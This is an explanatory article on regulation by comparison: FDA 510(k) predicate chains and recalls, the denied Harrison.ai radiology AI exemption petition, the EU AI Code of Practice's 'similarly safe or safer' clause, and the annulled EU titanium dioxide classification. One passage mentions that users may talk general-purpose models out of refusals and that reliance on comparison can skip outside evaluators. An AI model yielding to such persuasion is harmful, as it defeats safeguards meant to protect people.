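A firm whose new product has no record of its own can point to the record of a very similar product that the regulator has already let onto the market, and argue that the new one deserves the same treatment. American medical device law has made this argument routine. The FDA has cleared or approved more than 155,000 devices since 1976, and *Beyond the 510(k)* estimates that about 99 percent of them took the 510(k) route, which depends on similarity.

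### The test for substantial equivalence

The firm starts by choosing a predicate, a device already legally on the US market. The predicate can date from before 1976 or come from the De Novo route, but usually it was itself cleared through the 510(k) route for its similarity to an earlier device. Of the 141 main predicates for AI devices cleared in 2024, 137 had come through the 510(k) route, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The choice of predicate determines the new device's classification, its special controls and the evidence the firm has to supply, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*.

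The FDA then compares the two devices, which must have the same intended use. If their technology is also the same, they are substantially equivalent. If it differs, the FDA asks whether the difference raises new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. If so, the firm can't use that predicate. Otherwise the firm must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one, usually with laboratory tests and sometimes with clinical data.

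For example, a catheter with a slippery coating has the same use as an uncoated one, and the firm could test whether the coating flakes off. If the coating also released a drug, it would raise questions about dosage that don't apply to the uncoated catheter, and the comparison would probably fail. The device would then stay in class III unless the firm found a better predicate or made a De Novo request.

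The firm carries the burden of persuasion throughout, but it only has to prove that its device is comparable to the predicate. If the predicate is dangerous, an equally dangerous device can still pass. Nobody had to show that the devices sold before 1976 were safe. The Supreme Court relied on this point in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the 1996 case on injury claims, when it described the 510(k) process as concerned with equivalence rather than safety.

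In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reached a similar conclusion in a review the FDA requested. Its committee found that the 510(k) process was not designed to establish whether devices were safe and effective, and could not be made to do so while equivalence remained the legal standard, so it recommended replacing the process. The committee did not find that 510(k) devices were generally unsafe, and it thought the available data too poor to settle the question. The FDA has since revised the process rather than replacing it, and equivalence is still the legal test.

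### Small differences over many generations

If device B is close to device A, and C is close to B, C can still be some way from A. Suppose the tests can't detect a failure rate up to 10 percent higher than the predicate's, so that each comparison might let through an increase of that size. The worst case after *n* generations is:

*failure rate = original failure rate × 1.1ⁿ*

The rate is 10 percent higher after one generation, which may be tolerable, but 95 percent higher after seven, even though nobody made a mistake. Designs also improve, which would offset some of the increase, so the formula gives an upper limit rather than a forecast. But the procedure never requires anyone to compare the newest device with the first.

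Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the ancestry of 77 meshes, which surgeons implant to reinforce soft tissue, that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors, spread over an average of seven generations. Of the 74 meshes that named their predicates, 52 went back to products from before 1976. The other 22 could not be traced that far because the records ran out. One early product, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants. The public files contained no clinical data on any of the eleven meshes that had more than 100 descendants each.

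Twelve of the 74 meshes descended from at least one of three products that their makers recalled for serious flaws in design or materials after three to five years on sale. Descent doesn't prove that a mesh shares the flaw, since it may be based on some other feature. But a surgeon would have trouble tracing a mesh's descent, because each device's file lists only its immediate predicates.

The intended patients can change along the chain, as well as the product. EndeavorRx is a video game for treating attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *Digital Mental Health* recounts that the FDA authorized it in 2020 for children aged 8 to 12, on evidence from children, and extended it in 2023 to ages 8 to 17. In 2025 the agency cleared Prismira, another developer's product for adults aged 22 to 55, with EndeavorRx as the predicate. Prismira may have been tested on adults, since a 510(k) can include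 new trials, but an adult patient can learn very little from the 2020 authorization.

An AI device can also differ from its predicate in technology. More than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 had direct predicates that did not use AI, according to *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023). The intended use may well be the same in these cases. But a program trained on one hospital's scans can fail on another hospital's scanner, and the record of a predicate that was not trained on data is a poor guide to that risk.

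### When the predicate has been recalled

The FDA uses "recall" to mean the correction or removal of a product that breaks its rules. Class I recalls are the most serious, although class I devices carry the lowest risk. A device can still serve as a predicate after its maker voluntarily recalls it, as UCSF (2013) notes in an article on metal-on-metal hips, but not if the FDA has ordered it off the market.

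*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44 percent) had used a predicate with its own class I recall. The study also found that devices that had used recalled products as predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a class I recall (95 percent confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

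The study selected devices that had already been recalled, so the 44 percent figure is the share of those devices that had recalled predicates. It doesn't measure how often devices with recalled predicates later fail. The matched comparison is better evidence, though even a sixfold difference could come partly from the kind of product or from a company's poor quality control.

A larger study in the same issue of the medical journal JAMA found a smaller association. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11.4 percent had a class I or class II recall by the end of 2020. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). Only 0.8 percent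 of the sample, about 280 devices, had predicates with three or more ongoing recalls.

The two results differ less than they seem to. The second study counted milder recalls, which are much more common, and for predicates it considered only recalls that were still open. It also found slightly more recalls among devices that cited more predicates, and slightly fewer among those whose newest predicate was older. The last finding fits the idea that an old product's faults have had time to emerge.

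Neither study proves that copying a recalled product causes the next recall. The FDA could still reasonably ask for more evidence in these cases, because it only needs a sign that predicts problems to decide which products to examine more closely.

Recall rates are unsuitable for comparing the two main routes to market. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covered 2008 to 2017, found that devices with full premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time as 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times as likely to have a class I recall. Devices that go through premarket approval are riskier to begin with, so the result does not show that the 510(k) route makes devices safer.

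*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the recall database. Only 60 had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43 percent came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that the higher odds for publicly traded companies may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. HealthDay (2026) reports a study that found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 authorized AI devices.

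### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes software for reading X-rays and CT scans, tried to extend the argument from similarity. Its proposal would have let a firm with one earlier clearance sell further products of related types without any 510(k) review.

The consulting firm Rubrum Advising filed the petition for Harrison.ai on October 22, 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. In the petition, Rubrum complained of an "innovation gap" between the United States and other countries. It argued that makers often cut their products down for the American market, seeking clearance for a few narrow tasks when the full product can look for many conditions at once. According to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the affected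 product codes (the FDA's labels for subtypes of device) account for about 15 percent of the clearances on the agency's list of AI devices.

FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), the official notice of the petition, covers four device types:

| Type of software | What it does | Earlier clearance that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (medical image analyzers) | Marks places on an image for the radiologist to check | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
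| Diagnosis, for lesions suspicious of cancer | Scores a suspicious finding that the user has identified | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | Finds suspicious places and scores them | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
| Triage and notification | Flags urgent cases so that someone reads them sooner | Triage only |

The products would have stayed in class II. Their makers would still have had to meet the existing special controls, run a quality system and report injuries, and any firm could have kept using the 510(k) route. The petition also offered new controls, which the American College of Radiology (2026) sets out in its comment. Makers would monitor performance after sale, let users export the software's results and put the instructions inside the program. They could sell only to sites that had a training program for the device and whose main users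 were qualified to read the images unaided.

The statute required the FDA to publish the petition, take comments for 60 days and issue an order within 120 days of publication. If the agency didn't respond within 180 days of receiving the petition, the petition would count as granted. The FDA published its notice on December 29, so its order was due by April 28, 2026. But the 180 days, counted from October 22, ended on April 20, so without a response by then the petition would have been granted eight days before the order was due.

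If the FDA had not responded in time, the exemption would therefore have applied to every eligible maker without any finding that it was safe. Under the petitions described earlier, by contrast, a device stays in its class while the FDA delays. The petitioner still had to make a case, but the FDA had to act to prevent the exemption. It denied the petition on April 1, 19 days before the deadline.

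### The arguments and the FDA's answers

Harrison.ai's central claim was that a maker with a clearance has shown that it knows how to develop and test this kind of software. The FDA rejected this claim in a 16-page letter. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that a clearance holder may not be proficient in, or even have experience with, the processes used to develop the cleared device. Success with one product also does not show that the maker's methods would suit the next, because a new use may need different patients, different medical expertise and a different way of establishing the right answer for each image.

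As evidence, the agency looked at all the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years under one product code for detection or diagnosis software. Reviewers had put every one of them on hold, at least partly because of deficiencies in performance testing methods or results. Many of the makers already had an authorization for such software.

That is strong evidence against the petition's central claim, because if an earlier clearance reliably showed competence, at least some of the experienced firms should have avoided a hold. It is weaker evidence that the products were dangerous, since the FDA eventually cleared all of these submissions, and a hold can lead to anything from a clearer statistical analysis to a new study. The figure also covers only one code. Estimating how much harm the reviews prevented would require knowing how often firms changed the software itself, or narrowed its use,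 before clearance.

The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe or effective, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. This was meant to satisfy one of the exemption criteria the FDA has used since 1998. The agency answered that a patient's true condition is often unknown when the software gives its output. A radiologist looking at a mammogram can't definitively tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Missed cancers are probably even harder to notice, since a negative result gives nobody a reason to order the biopsy that would reveal the mistake.

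Experience with older software supports the FDA here. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) cites a large study of digital mammograms that radiologists read with and without traditional detection software. The software did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the overall rate of cancer detection, and some radiologists did worse with it. Clinics had widely adopted such programs before researchers established this. If users didn't notice that a product wasn't helping, they could easily miss a modest decline in the next version.

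Under the proposal, a clearance for detection software would count toward diagnosis software, and vice versa. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* quotes the petition's reason, which was that the special controls for the two types are "largely aligned, with all the same key elements". The FDA replied that the two tasks need different tests. A detection test measures how many real lesions the software marks and how many false marks it adds. In diagnosis, the user has already picked out the finding, so the test measures whether the score separates cancers from harmless lumps. Software could do one task well and the other badly. Similar headings in two sets of rules don't show that a firm has passed similar tests, and the petition itself accepted this for triage, where only a triage clearance would count.

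The last dispute was over who would judge the monitoring of devices after sale. Each maker would have assessed its own device's risk and decided what monitoring plan was proportionate. The FDA's objection, which is hard to answer, was that it would have no mechanism for evaluating these individual plans.

Monitoring can replace review only if someone outside the company can tell a good monitoring plan from a bad one, and a firm that underestimates its product's risk will also plan too little monitoring. The FDA also argued that it lacked the legal power to grant such an exemption, according to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

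### Supporters, opponents and the company's reply

Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes several from both sides. Lunit, another maker of radiology AI, argued that for experienced firms, repeating 510(k) clearance for every small update or new type of lesion adds a lot of cost and delay but little safety. Quibim, also a vendor, supported the exemption if it came with mandatory transparency and user training. It said the current route pushes makers to build products that look for a single finding, while a radiologist has to consider the whole image.

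Lunit also praised the proposal for keeping out "unproven manufacturers". The exemption would have benefited firms that already held clearances, since newcomers would still have faced the full process. By contrast, Rogers found that moving devices to a lower class mainly helped firms with little FDA experience.

But the industry was divided. RevealDx, which had won a clearance that same month, asked the FDA to reject the petition entirely because nobody had established that monitoring after sale works for these products. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, said the existing process filters out weak algorithms.

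The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) made the most detailed case against relying on a maker's history. RSNA (2026) argued that software that reads mammograms well may do badly on lung nodules, because the patients, scan physics and typical image flaws all differ. It also pointed out that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small updates.

The American College of Radiology neither endorsed nor opposed the petition, but listed changes it wanted if the FDA granted the exemption. Its members worried that hospitals would have to check the software without being paid for it, and that small practices couldn't do it. Exempt products would also have no 510(k) summary, currently the main public source on how a device performs. The college wanted makers to take part in an independent national registry, and gave its own as an example. It therefore had a stake in the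 proposal, though an outside registry would have dealt with part of the FDA's objection to monitoring plans that only the maker judges.

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai replied to the finding about holds by arguing that if every submission runs into trouble, even those from experienced makers, the FDA's expectations may be at fault. The company describes the finding more loosely than Carey does. It refers to all submissions filed, whereas the FDA counted only those it had cleared, and it says that performance testing was the problem "in most cases", whereas the FDA included it in every case. Still, the argument has some force, because a requirement that nobody meets at the first attempt may be badly explained or unnecessarily hard. We can't tell from the number of holds whether the firms or the requirement were to blame.

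Harrison.ai now wants the FDA to change what evidence it asks makers for. A maker may currently have to run a study in which several radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. Harrison.ai would rather rely mainly on tests of the software alone, which cost less, and on data from patients abroad. The American College of Radiology was open to testing the software alone, provided that only qualified readers could use it. But such tests can't show whether radiologists will trust the software too much, and the experience with mammography is a reason to keep testing radiologists and software together.

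Harrison.ai makes a better point when it says that the FDA tracks withdrawals and refusals but doesn't systematically track cases in which a maker drops findings or narrows a product's use to get it through review. Figures on those cases would help both sides by showing what patients lose through review and how often review removes a claim that the maker couldn't support.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

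The FDA suggested that makers could achieve some of the petition's aims with a predetermined change control plan. In such a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must reach. The FDA reviews the plan with the original product. The maker can then release updates without a new submission if they stay within the plan. The agency's current guidance on these plans dates from August 2025, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after sale.

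For instance, a maker of software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals. The maker would commit to testing each version on a fixed set of cases and releasing it only if it missed no more collapsed lungs than before. The FDA wouldn't see each result before release, but it would already have approved the test and the pass mark, which Harrison.ai's proposal left to the maker.

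These plans also limit drift. Under the 2022 law that authorized them, only the version that the FDA cleared can serve as a predicate, so other firms can't base their comparisons on unreviewed updates released under the plan.

Harrison.ai objects, correctly, that the plans don't solve its main problem, the cost of getting software that covers many findings onto the market. A plan suits foreseeable improvements to a known product, and the company wanted to sell new products. RSNA, by contrast, would make the plans mandatory and give both radiologists and vendors a way to report software that performs differently from what its plan described.

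### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

The EU uses a comparison of this kind for general-purpose AI. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to systemic-risk models, the Act's stricter class. A developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, including skipping tests by independent outside evaluators for the risk in question. The model stays in the stricter class. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

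The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have completed the code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes that a company has this knowledge of its own models. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

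The developer then has to show that the new model is no riskier than the reference model. It must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference between the two, such as access to new tools or weaker safeguards, that is likely to raise the risk. Where the developer is unsure, it has to leave a safety margin.

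The allowance for older models resembles the treatment of devices from before 1976. In both cases, a product can become the standard of comparison because of its age, without passing the full assessment. The allowance probably matters less for AI, because capabilities have risen so fast that a leading new model would score well above anything from before July 2025. It is therefore mostly useful for smaller or cheaper models.

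The code also handles chains of comparisons better. A reference model from after July 2025 must have gone through the full process, which on a plain reading excludes a model that skipped part of it by relying on a comparison. Each new model is then one step from either a fully assessed model or one of the older models, so small differences can't build up over seven generations. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the skipped work. By contrast, when a maker recalls a mesh, meshes whose clearance traces back to it stay on sale unless somebody acts against them individually.

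The analogy with medical devices is weakest on intended use. A catheter has one job, and the FDA can ask whether a new one does that job as safely as one already cleared. A general-purpose model has no single job, and two models with the same score on a test of biological knowledge may differ in how persistently they work through a long task or how easily a user can talk them out of a refusal. The code's condition about other known differences is meant to address this, but it covers only differences the developer knows about, and a developer that relies on the comparison can skip the outside evaluators who might find the rest.

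The developer also makes the judgment itself. It has to report its reasoning to the AI Office, but the model can go on sale without the office's agreement, whereas a device going through a 510(k) needs the FDA's agreement first. In this respect the EU comparison is closer to what Harrison.ai proposed than to the 510(k) process the company wanted to avoid.

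## Toxicity tests, exposure and errors in the classifying study

Regulators can't test a suspected carcinogen on people, so they classify chemicals mostly from animal experiments. They compare the results with the health of exposed workers and with what scientists know about how the substance causes harm. Companies that object usually argue that the key study is unreliable, that the mechanism doesn't apply to people, or that real exposure is too low to matter. Makers and users of titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paint, plastics, medicines and toys, made all three arguments against an EU cancer classification. The expert committee recommended a milder class than the one France had proposed. In 2025 the companies got the classification removed because of a gap in one of the committee's calculations.

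### From rat tumors to a risk class

*Titanium dioxide* (2025), an account of the case by the law firm ALTIUS, describes three categories of carcinogen in EU law: 1A for known human carcinogens, 1B for presumed ones and 2 for suspected ones. Category 1A normally requires human studies that establish cause. Animal studies can justify 1B if they find malignant tumors in two species, in two independent studies of one species, or in both sexes in one well-conducted study. A single study of one sex can also be enough if the tumors are unusual in number or kind. The committee treats these conditions as indications and weighs them with everything else.

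In May 2016 the French health and safety agency ANSES proposed category 1B for titanium dioxide by inhalation. The proposal drew 514 comments, and the industry unanimously opposed any classification. The EU's Committee for Risk Assessment gave its answer in ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017). Two studies of rats that breathed the dust for two years were central to it:

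| | Lee and colleagues (1985) | Heinrich and colleagues (1995) |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | Both sexes | Females only |
| Size of single particles | 200–300 nanometers | 15–40 nanometers |
| Exposure | 6 hours a day, 5 days a week | 18 hours a day, 5 days a week |
| Dust in the air (mg/m³) | 10, 50 or 250 | About 10 |
| Dust in the lungs after two years | 26.5, 124 or 665 mg | About 40 mg |
| Main tumors | Benign, in 25 of 151 rats at the top dose and 2 of 156 controls | Malignant (adenocarcinoma), in 13 of 100 rats and 1 of 217 controls |

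Companies argued that the exposure in the Lee study, 250 milligrams per cubic meter, was more than the animals could tolerate. The committee agreed that the exposure was excessive and decided that the study could not support a classification on its own.

That left the Heinrich study as the only inhalation experiment with an increase in malignant tumors. France itself had given it a low reliability score because it tested only one sex and one concentration, which varied between 7 and 15 milligrams, and did not fully describe the material. The committee thought these faults were too small to undermine the result. It also found some support for the result in experiments that put particles directly into rats' windpipes and in studies of similar dusts.

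The committee then went through the conditions for category 1B. It found no increase in tumors in a second species, no malignant tumors in both sexes and nothing unusual about their number or type. The condition requiring two independent studies was met only if the committee counted studies of other dusts. On September 14, 2017, it recommended category 2 by consensus.

### Lung overload and the argument about mechanism

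Macrophages are cells that swallow particles in the lung and carry them away. When a rat breathes too much dust, its macrophages fill up and slow down, dust accumulates and the lung becomes chronically inflamed. Toxicologists call this lung overload. The committee considered it plausible that the inflammation releases reactive forms of oxygen, which damage the DNA of nearby cells and eventually cause tumors. If so, titanium dioxide would not have to react with DNA itself to cause tumors, and it should cause none below some level of dust.

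Companies argued that people's lungs respond differently. Tom Bowtell, head of the British Coatings Federation, said in Polymers Paint Colour Journal that the effect "would not happen in human lungs". The evidence supports the weaker claim that the response varies between species. In one set of experiments, animals breathed air containing 250 milligrams of dust per cubic meter for 13 weeks. Afterwards, the lungs took 110 days to clear half the dust in hamsters, 621 days in mice and 838 days in rats. Only the rats developed scarring and abnormal changes in the cells lining the lung, even though the mice's lungs were nearly as slow to clear.

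Dust also settles in different places in rats and people. Rats that breathed diesel soot kept about 80 percent of it in the air spaces, where the tumors are thought to start. Coal miners with low exposure had nearly 70 percent of their dust in the tissue between the air spaces. However, the comparison involves two different dusts, and about 30 percent of the miners' dust was still in the air spaces.

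One type of tumor in the rats, a cyst-like growth full of keratin, appears to occur only in rats. The committee accepted this, but the rats also developed adenocarcinoma, a common human lung cancer. No one had a good cancer study in another species. The mice in the Heinrich experiment breathed the dust for only 13.5 months, and 30 percent of the untreated mice developed lung tumors, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

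The standard of proof was decisive. EU guidance allowed the committee to disregard the rat tumors only if their mechanism was "conclusively determined not to be operative in humans". The committee thought people were probably less sensitive than rats, but it could not rule out a hazard.

Driscoll (2022), in *Review of Lung Particle Overload, Rat Lung Cancer, and the Conclusions*, reports that 15 experts who met in Edinburgh in 2019 reached a different conclusion. They included Uwe Heinrich, first author on the disputed study, and employees of the chemical companies BASF and Evonik. The panel concluded that, without supporting data from other species, rat tumors caused by overload should not count as evidence of a cancer hazard for people. The panel and the committee considered much the same evidence, but they could disagree even if they interpreted every experiment the same way, because the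 panel wanted a reason to extend the finding to people, whereas the EU guidance required a conclusive reason not to.

The committee and Driscoll also differed over coal miners. The committee noted that some miners had as much dust per gram of lung as heavily overloaded rats, so an overloaded rat was not an absurd model of a person. Driscoll objects that coal dust can contain quartz and metals that are themselves toxic, and that even heavily exposed miners have not shown a marked slowing of clearance. The second objection is stronger, because every later step in the mechanism depends on clearance slowing first.

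### What healthy workers can prove

The companies' third argument was that workers exposed to titanium dioxide don't get more lung cancer. The largest study the committee reviewed followed 15,017 workers at 11 European companies. Their lung cancer death rate was 19 to 23 percent above national rates, depending on the statistical model. But the most exposed workers had a slightly lower risk than the least exposed, many factories were in regions with more lung cancer than the national average, and the study did not adjust for smoking.

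Two studies of the same three DuPont plants in the United States show how much the comparison group matters. Workers there had 10 percent fewer lung cancer deaths than the American population, but 35 percent more (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 66 percent) than DuPont employees who did not make titanium dioxide. People with jobs tend to be healthier than the population as a whole, so the second comparison is probably fairer. But the risk again did not rise steadily with exposure.

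The committee used rat data to estimate how large an effect such studies would need to detect. If people were as sensitive as rats, a working lifetime at 5 to 25 milligrams per cubic meter would cause lung cancer in an extra 10 percent of workers. Average exposure in the European factories was at most about 0.7 milligrams. If risk is proportional to exposure:

*lowest extra risk = 10% × 0.7 ÷ 25 = 0.3%*

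*highest extra risk = 10% × 0.7 ÷ 5 = 1.4%*

About 5 to 7 percent of the general population gets lung cancer, so the higher figure would raise the rate by 20 to 28 percent. The European study found roughly this excess, but smoking and regional differences could also explain it. The committee expected the true risk to be lower than its estimate, and an effect of 0.3 percent would be almost impossible to detect in such a study.

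Companies cannot avoid an EU hazard classification by showing that exposure is low. In this case, low exposure also weakened their best human evidence, because the health of workers in cleaner factories could show less about the dust's effects.

### The density calculation

The European Commission followed the committee's recommendation in a regulation dated October 4, 2019, and published in February 2020. The classification covered powders in which at least 1 percent of the particles were 10 micrometers or less across. A note added that the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to impair the lungs' ability to clear it, according to the opening of the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022).

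The committee had set aside the Lee study because of excessive overload, so it needed a reason to keep the Heinrich study. Measured clearance times did not clearly distinguish the two. The Heinrich rats took about 368 days to clear half the dust, while other experiments at Lee's top concentration gave 330 days in one and 838 in another. An OECD guidance document discourages exposures that raise this half-clearance time above about a year, but the committee saw no specific justification for that limit.

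The committee instead relied on a method by the toxicologist Paul Morrow, which estimates how much of the macrophages' volume the dust fills. In Morrow's account, clearance slows markedly at 6 percent and almost stops at about 60 percent. Morrow put the total volume of macrophages in a rat's lung at 25 cubic millimeters, so:

*share filled = mass of dust ÷ (density of dust × 25 mm³)*

The Heinrich rats had about 40 milligrams of dust in their lungs. The committee used a density of 4.3 milligrams per cubic millimeter, the value for solid titanium dioxide. At that density, the dust takes up 40 ÷ 4.3 = 9.3 cubic millimeters, or 37 percent of the macrophages' volume, which the committee rounded to 40 percent. Because this was below 60 percent, the committee treated the overload as marked but not excessive.

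The Heinrich study used nanoparticles, which tend to clump together. A clump contains gaps, so it has a lower density and takes up more room than the same mass of solid material. The first row below uses the committee's density, and the other rows show the effect of lower densities.

| Density (mg/mm³) | Volume of 40 mg of dust | Share of macrophage volume |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 9.3 mm³ | 37% |
| 2.7 | 14.8 mm³ | 59% |
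| 2.0 | 20.0 mm³ | 80% |
| 1.6 | 25.0 mm³ | 100% |

The result exceeds the 60 percent threshold when the density falls just below 2.7, which happens if gaps make up about 38 percent of a clump. Equal-sized balls poured into a jar leave roughly that much empty space, so the companies did not need an unusual assumption. If the result did exceed the threshold, the committee's reason for rejecting the Lee study also applied to the Heinrich study.

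The method is rough. The committee described it as perhaps not generally accepted, and used it to help structure the discussion. The Heinrich rats were also still clearing some dust, whatever the formula gives. The committee might have been able to defend the study on that ground. But its opinion mentions clumping only in connection with airborne particle size, and the committee then used 4.3 in the overload calculation without explaining why clumping made no difference.

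### What the courts decided

On November 23, 2022, the EU's General Court annulled the classification on two grounds (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019*, 2022). On the first, it held that the committee had ignored the lower density of clumps, that the committee's finding of acceptable overload was therefore implausible, and that the Commission had repeated the error.

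The second ground was that a carcinogen must have an "intrinsic property" to cause cancer, which the General Court interpreted as a property the substance has in and of itself. The hazard from titanium dioxide depended on the size, form and quantity of the particles, and arose only in overload. The committee had written that this hazard was not intrinsic toxicity "in a classical sense", though it thought the law still allowed classification.

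The quantity of dust needed is a poor reason to call a property extrinsic, because every poison is harmful only at a large enough dose. The companies made a better argument when they pointed out that many poorly soluble dusts have the same effect, which suggests that titanium dioxide's chemistry contributes little to it. They warned that the committee's reasoning would require a cancer classification for any insoluble solid.

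France and the Commission appealed. On August 1, 2025, the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals but replaced part of the General Court's reasoning. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court had exceeded its powers by deciding for itself whether 4.3 was an appropriate density, because that required a scientific assessment. But the General Court was right that the committee had failed to take all relevant factors into account, so the annulment stood.

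*Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025) quotes the Court of Justice's ruling that an authority with broad discretion must be able to show that it "actually exercised" that discretion by considering everything relevant. Nothing in the committee's opinion showed that it had considered clumping when it chose the density, and scientific uncertainty did not excuse the omission. The Court also agreed that the density calculation was decisive in the committee's acceptance of the Heinrich study. It did not examine the "intrinsic property" ground, because the General Court had added that only for completeness.

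The Court of Justice did not decide which density was right, whether the Heinrich study was sound or whether titanium dioxide causes cancer in people. After the 2022 judgment, the manufacturers' association TDMA (2022) announced a ruling that the substance "is not a category 2 carcinogen by inhalation". This statement is correct about the substance's legal status but could easily be mistaken for a finding of safety. The ruling allows a new proposal, and a committee that considered clumping and gave sound reasons could recommend the same class again.

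The *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) confirmed on December 10, 2025, that the entry and its accompanying notes were void. Suppliers are again classifying the powder themselves.

### Objections to the judgment

Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General who independently advised the Court of Justice on the case, had recommended overturning the annulment. She wrote that "the courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists". She thought the committee knew about clumping but still chose the standard density, and that a poor explanation did not prove it had ignored a relevant fact. She would have let judges intervene if the chosen option were scientifically impossible. Kila, a lawyer who welcomes the ruling as a win for industry, replies that hardly any challenger could prove scientific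 impossibility.

Bailleux criticizes the Court of Justice from the other direction, arguing that it relied on conceptual distinctions to avoid a genuine review of the scientific assessment. ALTIUS also describes the line between finding an error and supplying the right answer as subtle. Judges can't call clumping relevant without making some scientific judgment, but the judgment here was small and anybody could check it, since a plausible change in one number reverses the committee's conclusion. Asking the committee to explain that number seems reasonable and much more modest than choosing the number for it.

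The consumer group foodwatch called the judgment a victory for industrial lobbies and said it would encourage more challenges to hazard classifications. It also accused companies of refusing for years to give ECHA adequate information on the nanoparticle forms. If that accusation is true, the firms benefited from a gap in the assessment of a material they knew better than anyone. The committee could still have accounted for the density, because it was already known that nanoparticles tend to clump.

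The Dutch public health institute, RIVM (2025), still supports category 2 as a precaution. It thinks science can't completely rule out human lung tumors at high exposure, and it regrets that the Court of Justice didn't define "intrinsic property".

More data may come from a separate EU procedure. The German risk institute BfR reports that companies received a request in July 2021 for missing data on whether different forms of titanium dioxide damage genes, with results expected in 2024. ECHA's *Decision on Substance Evaluation* orders tests of 11 forms in rats' lungs. Each form must be tested at three concentrations, and the highest should be clearly toxic but avoid overloading the lungs where feasible. The companies' main defense is that the dust is harmful only when it overloads the lungs. DNA damage without overload would undermine that claim, while finding no damage would support it.

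The same pigment fared differently in food, where the EU banned it as an additive in 2022 because its food safety authority could not rule out damage to genes.

### American rules on exposure

American law gives companies more ways to argue about exposure. In *American Chemistry Council v. Johnson* (2005), the dispute was over what kind of exposure counts. Methyl ethyl ketone is a solvent used in paints and adhesives. The chemical industry asked the EPA to remove it from the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of industrial releases. The EPA refused because the vapor helps form ozone in sunlight, and ozone damages people's lungs.

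The D.C. Circuit ruled for the industry. It held that a chemical belongs on the register only if exposure to the chemical itself causes the harm, and the EPA was relying on harm from ozone. The EPA then removed the solvent from the register. The companies won on the meaning of the statute, so the court did not need to dispute that the vapor contributes to smog.

The solvent was also on the Clean Air Act's separate list of hazardous air pollutants, and the industry needed evidence to get it removed. In its petition, the industry compared estimated concentrations in the air around factories with the level the EPA considered safe to breathe over a lifetime. The EPA had raised that level from 1 to 5 milligrams per cubic meter in 2003, after reassessing the toxicity studies. It removed the solvent from the list in December 2005, after concluding that outdoor exposure could not reasonably be expected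 to cause harm.

A company that wants its waste taken off the hazardous waste list makes an even more local argument about exposure. It normally has to measure the total amount of each harmful constituent and test how much would leach out in a landfill. In the standard test, a laboratory tumbles the waste for about 18 hours in 20 times its weight of dilute acid, then measures what has dissolved. The company must also show that the waste is not hazardous for any other reason, such as being flammable or corrosive.

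The EPA uses a model to estimate how much the leached chemical would be diluted before it reached somebody's well:

*concentration at the well = concentration in the leachate ÷ dilution factor*

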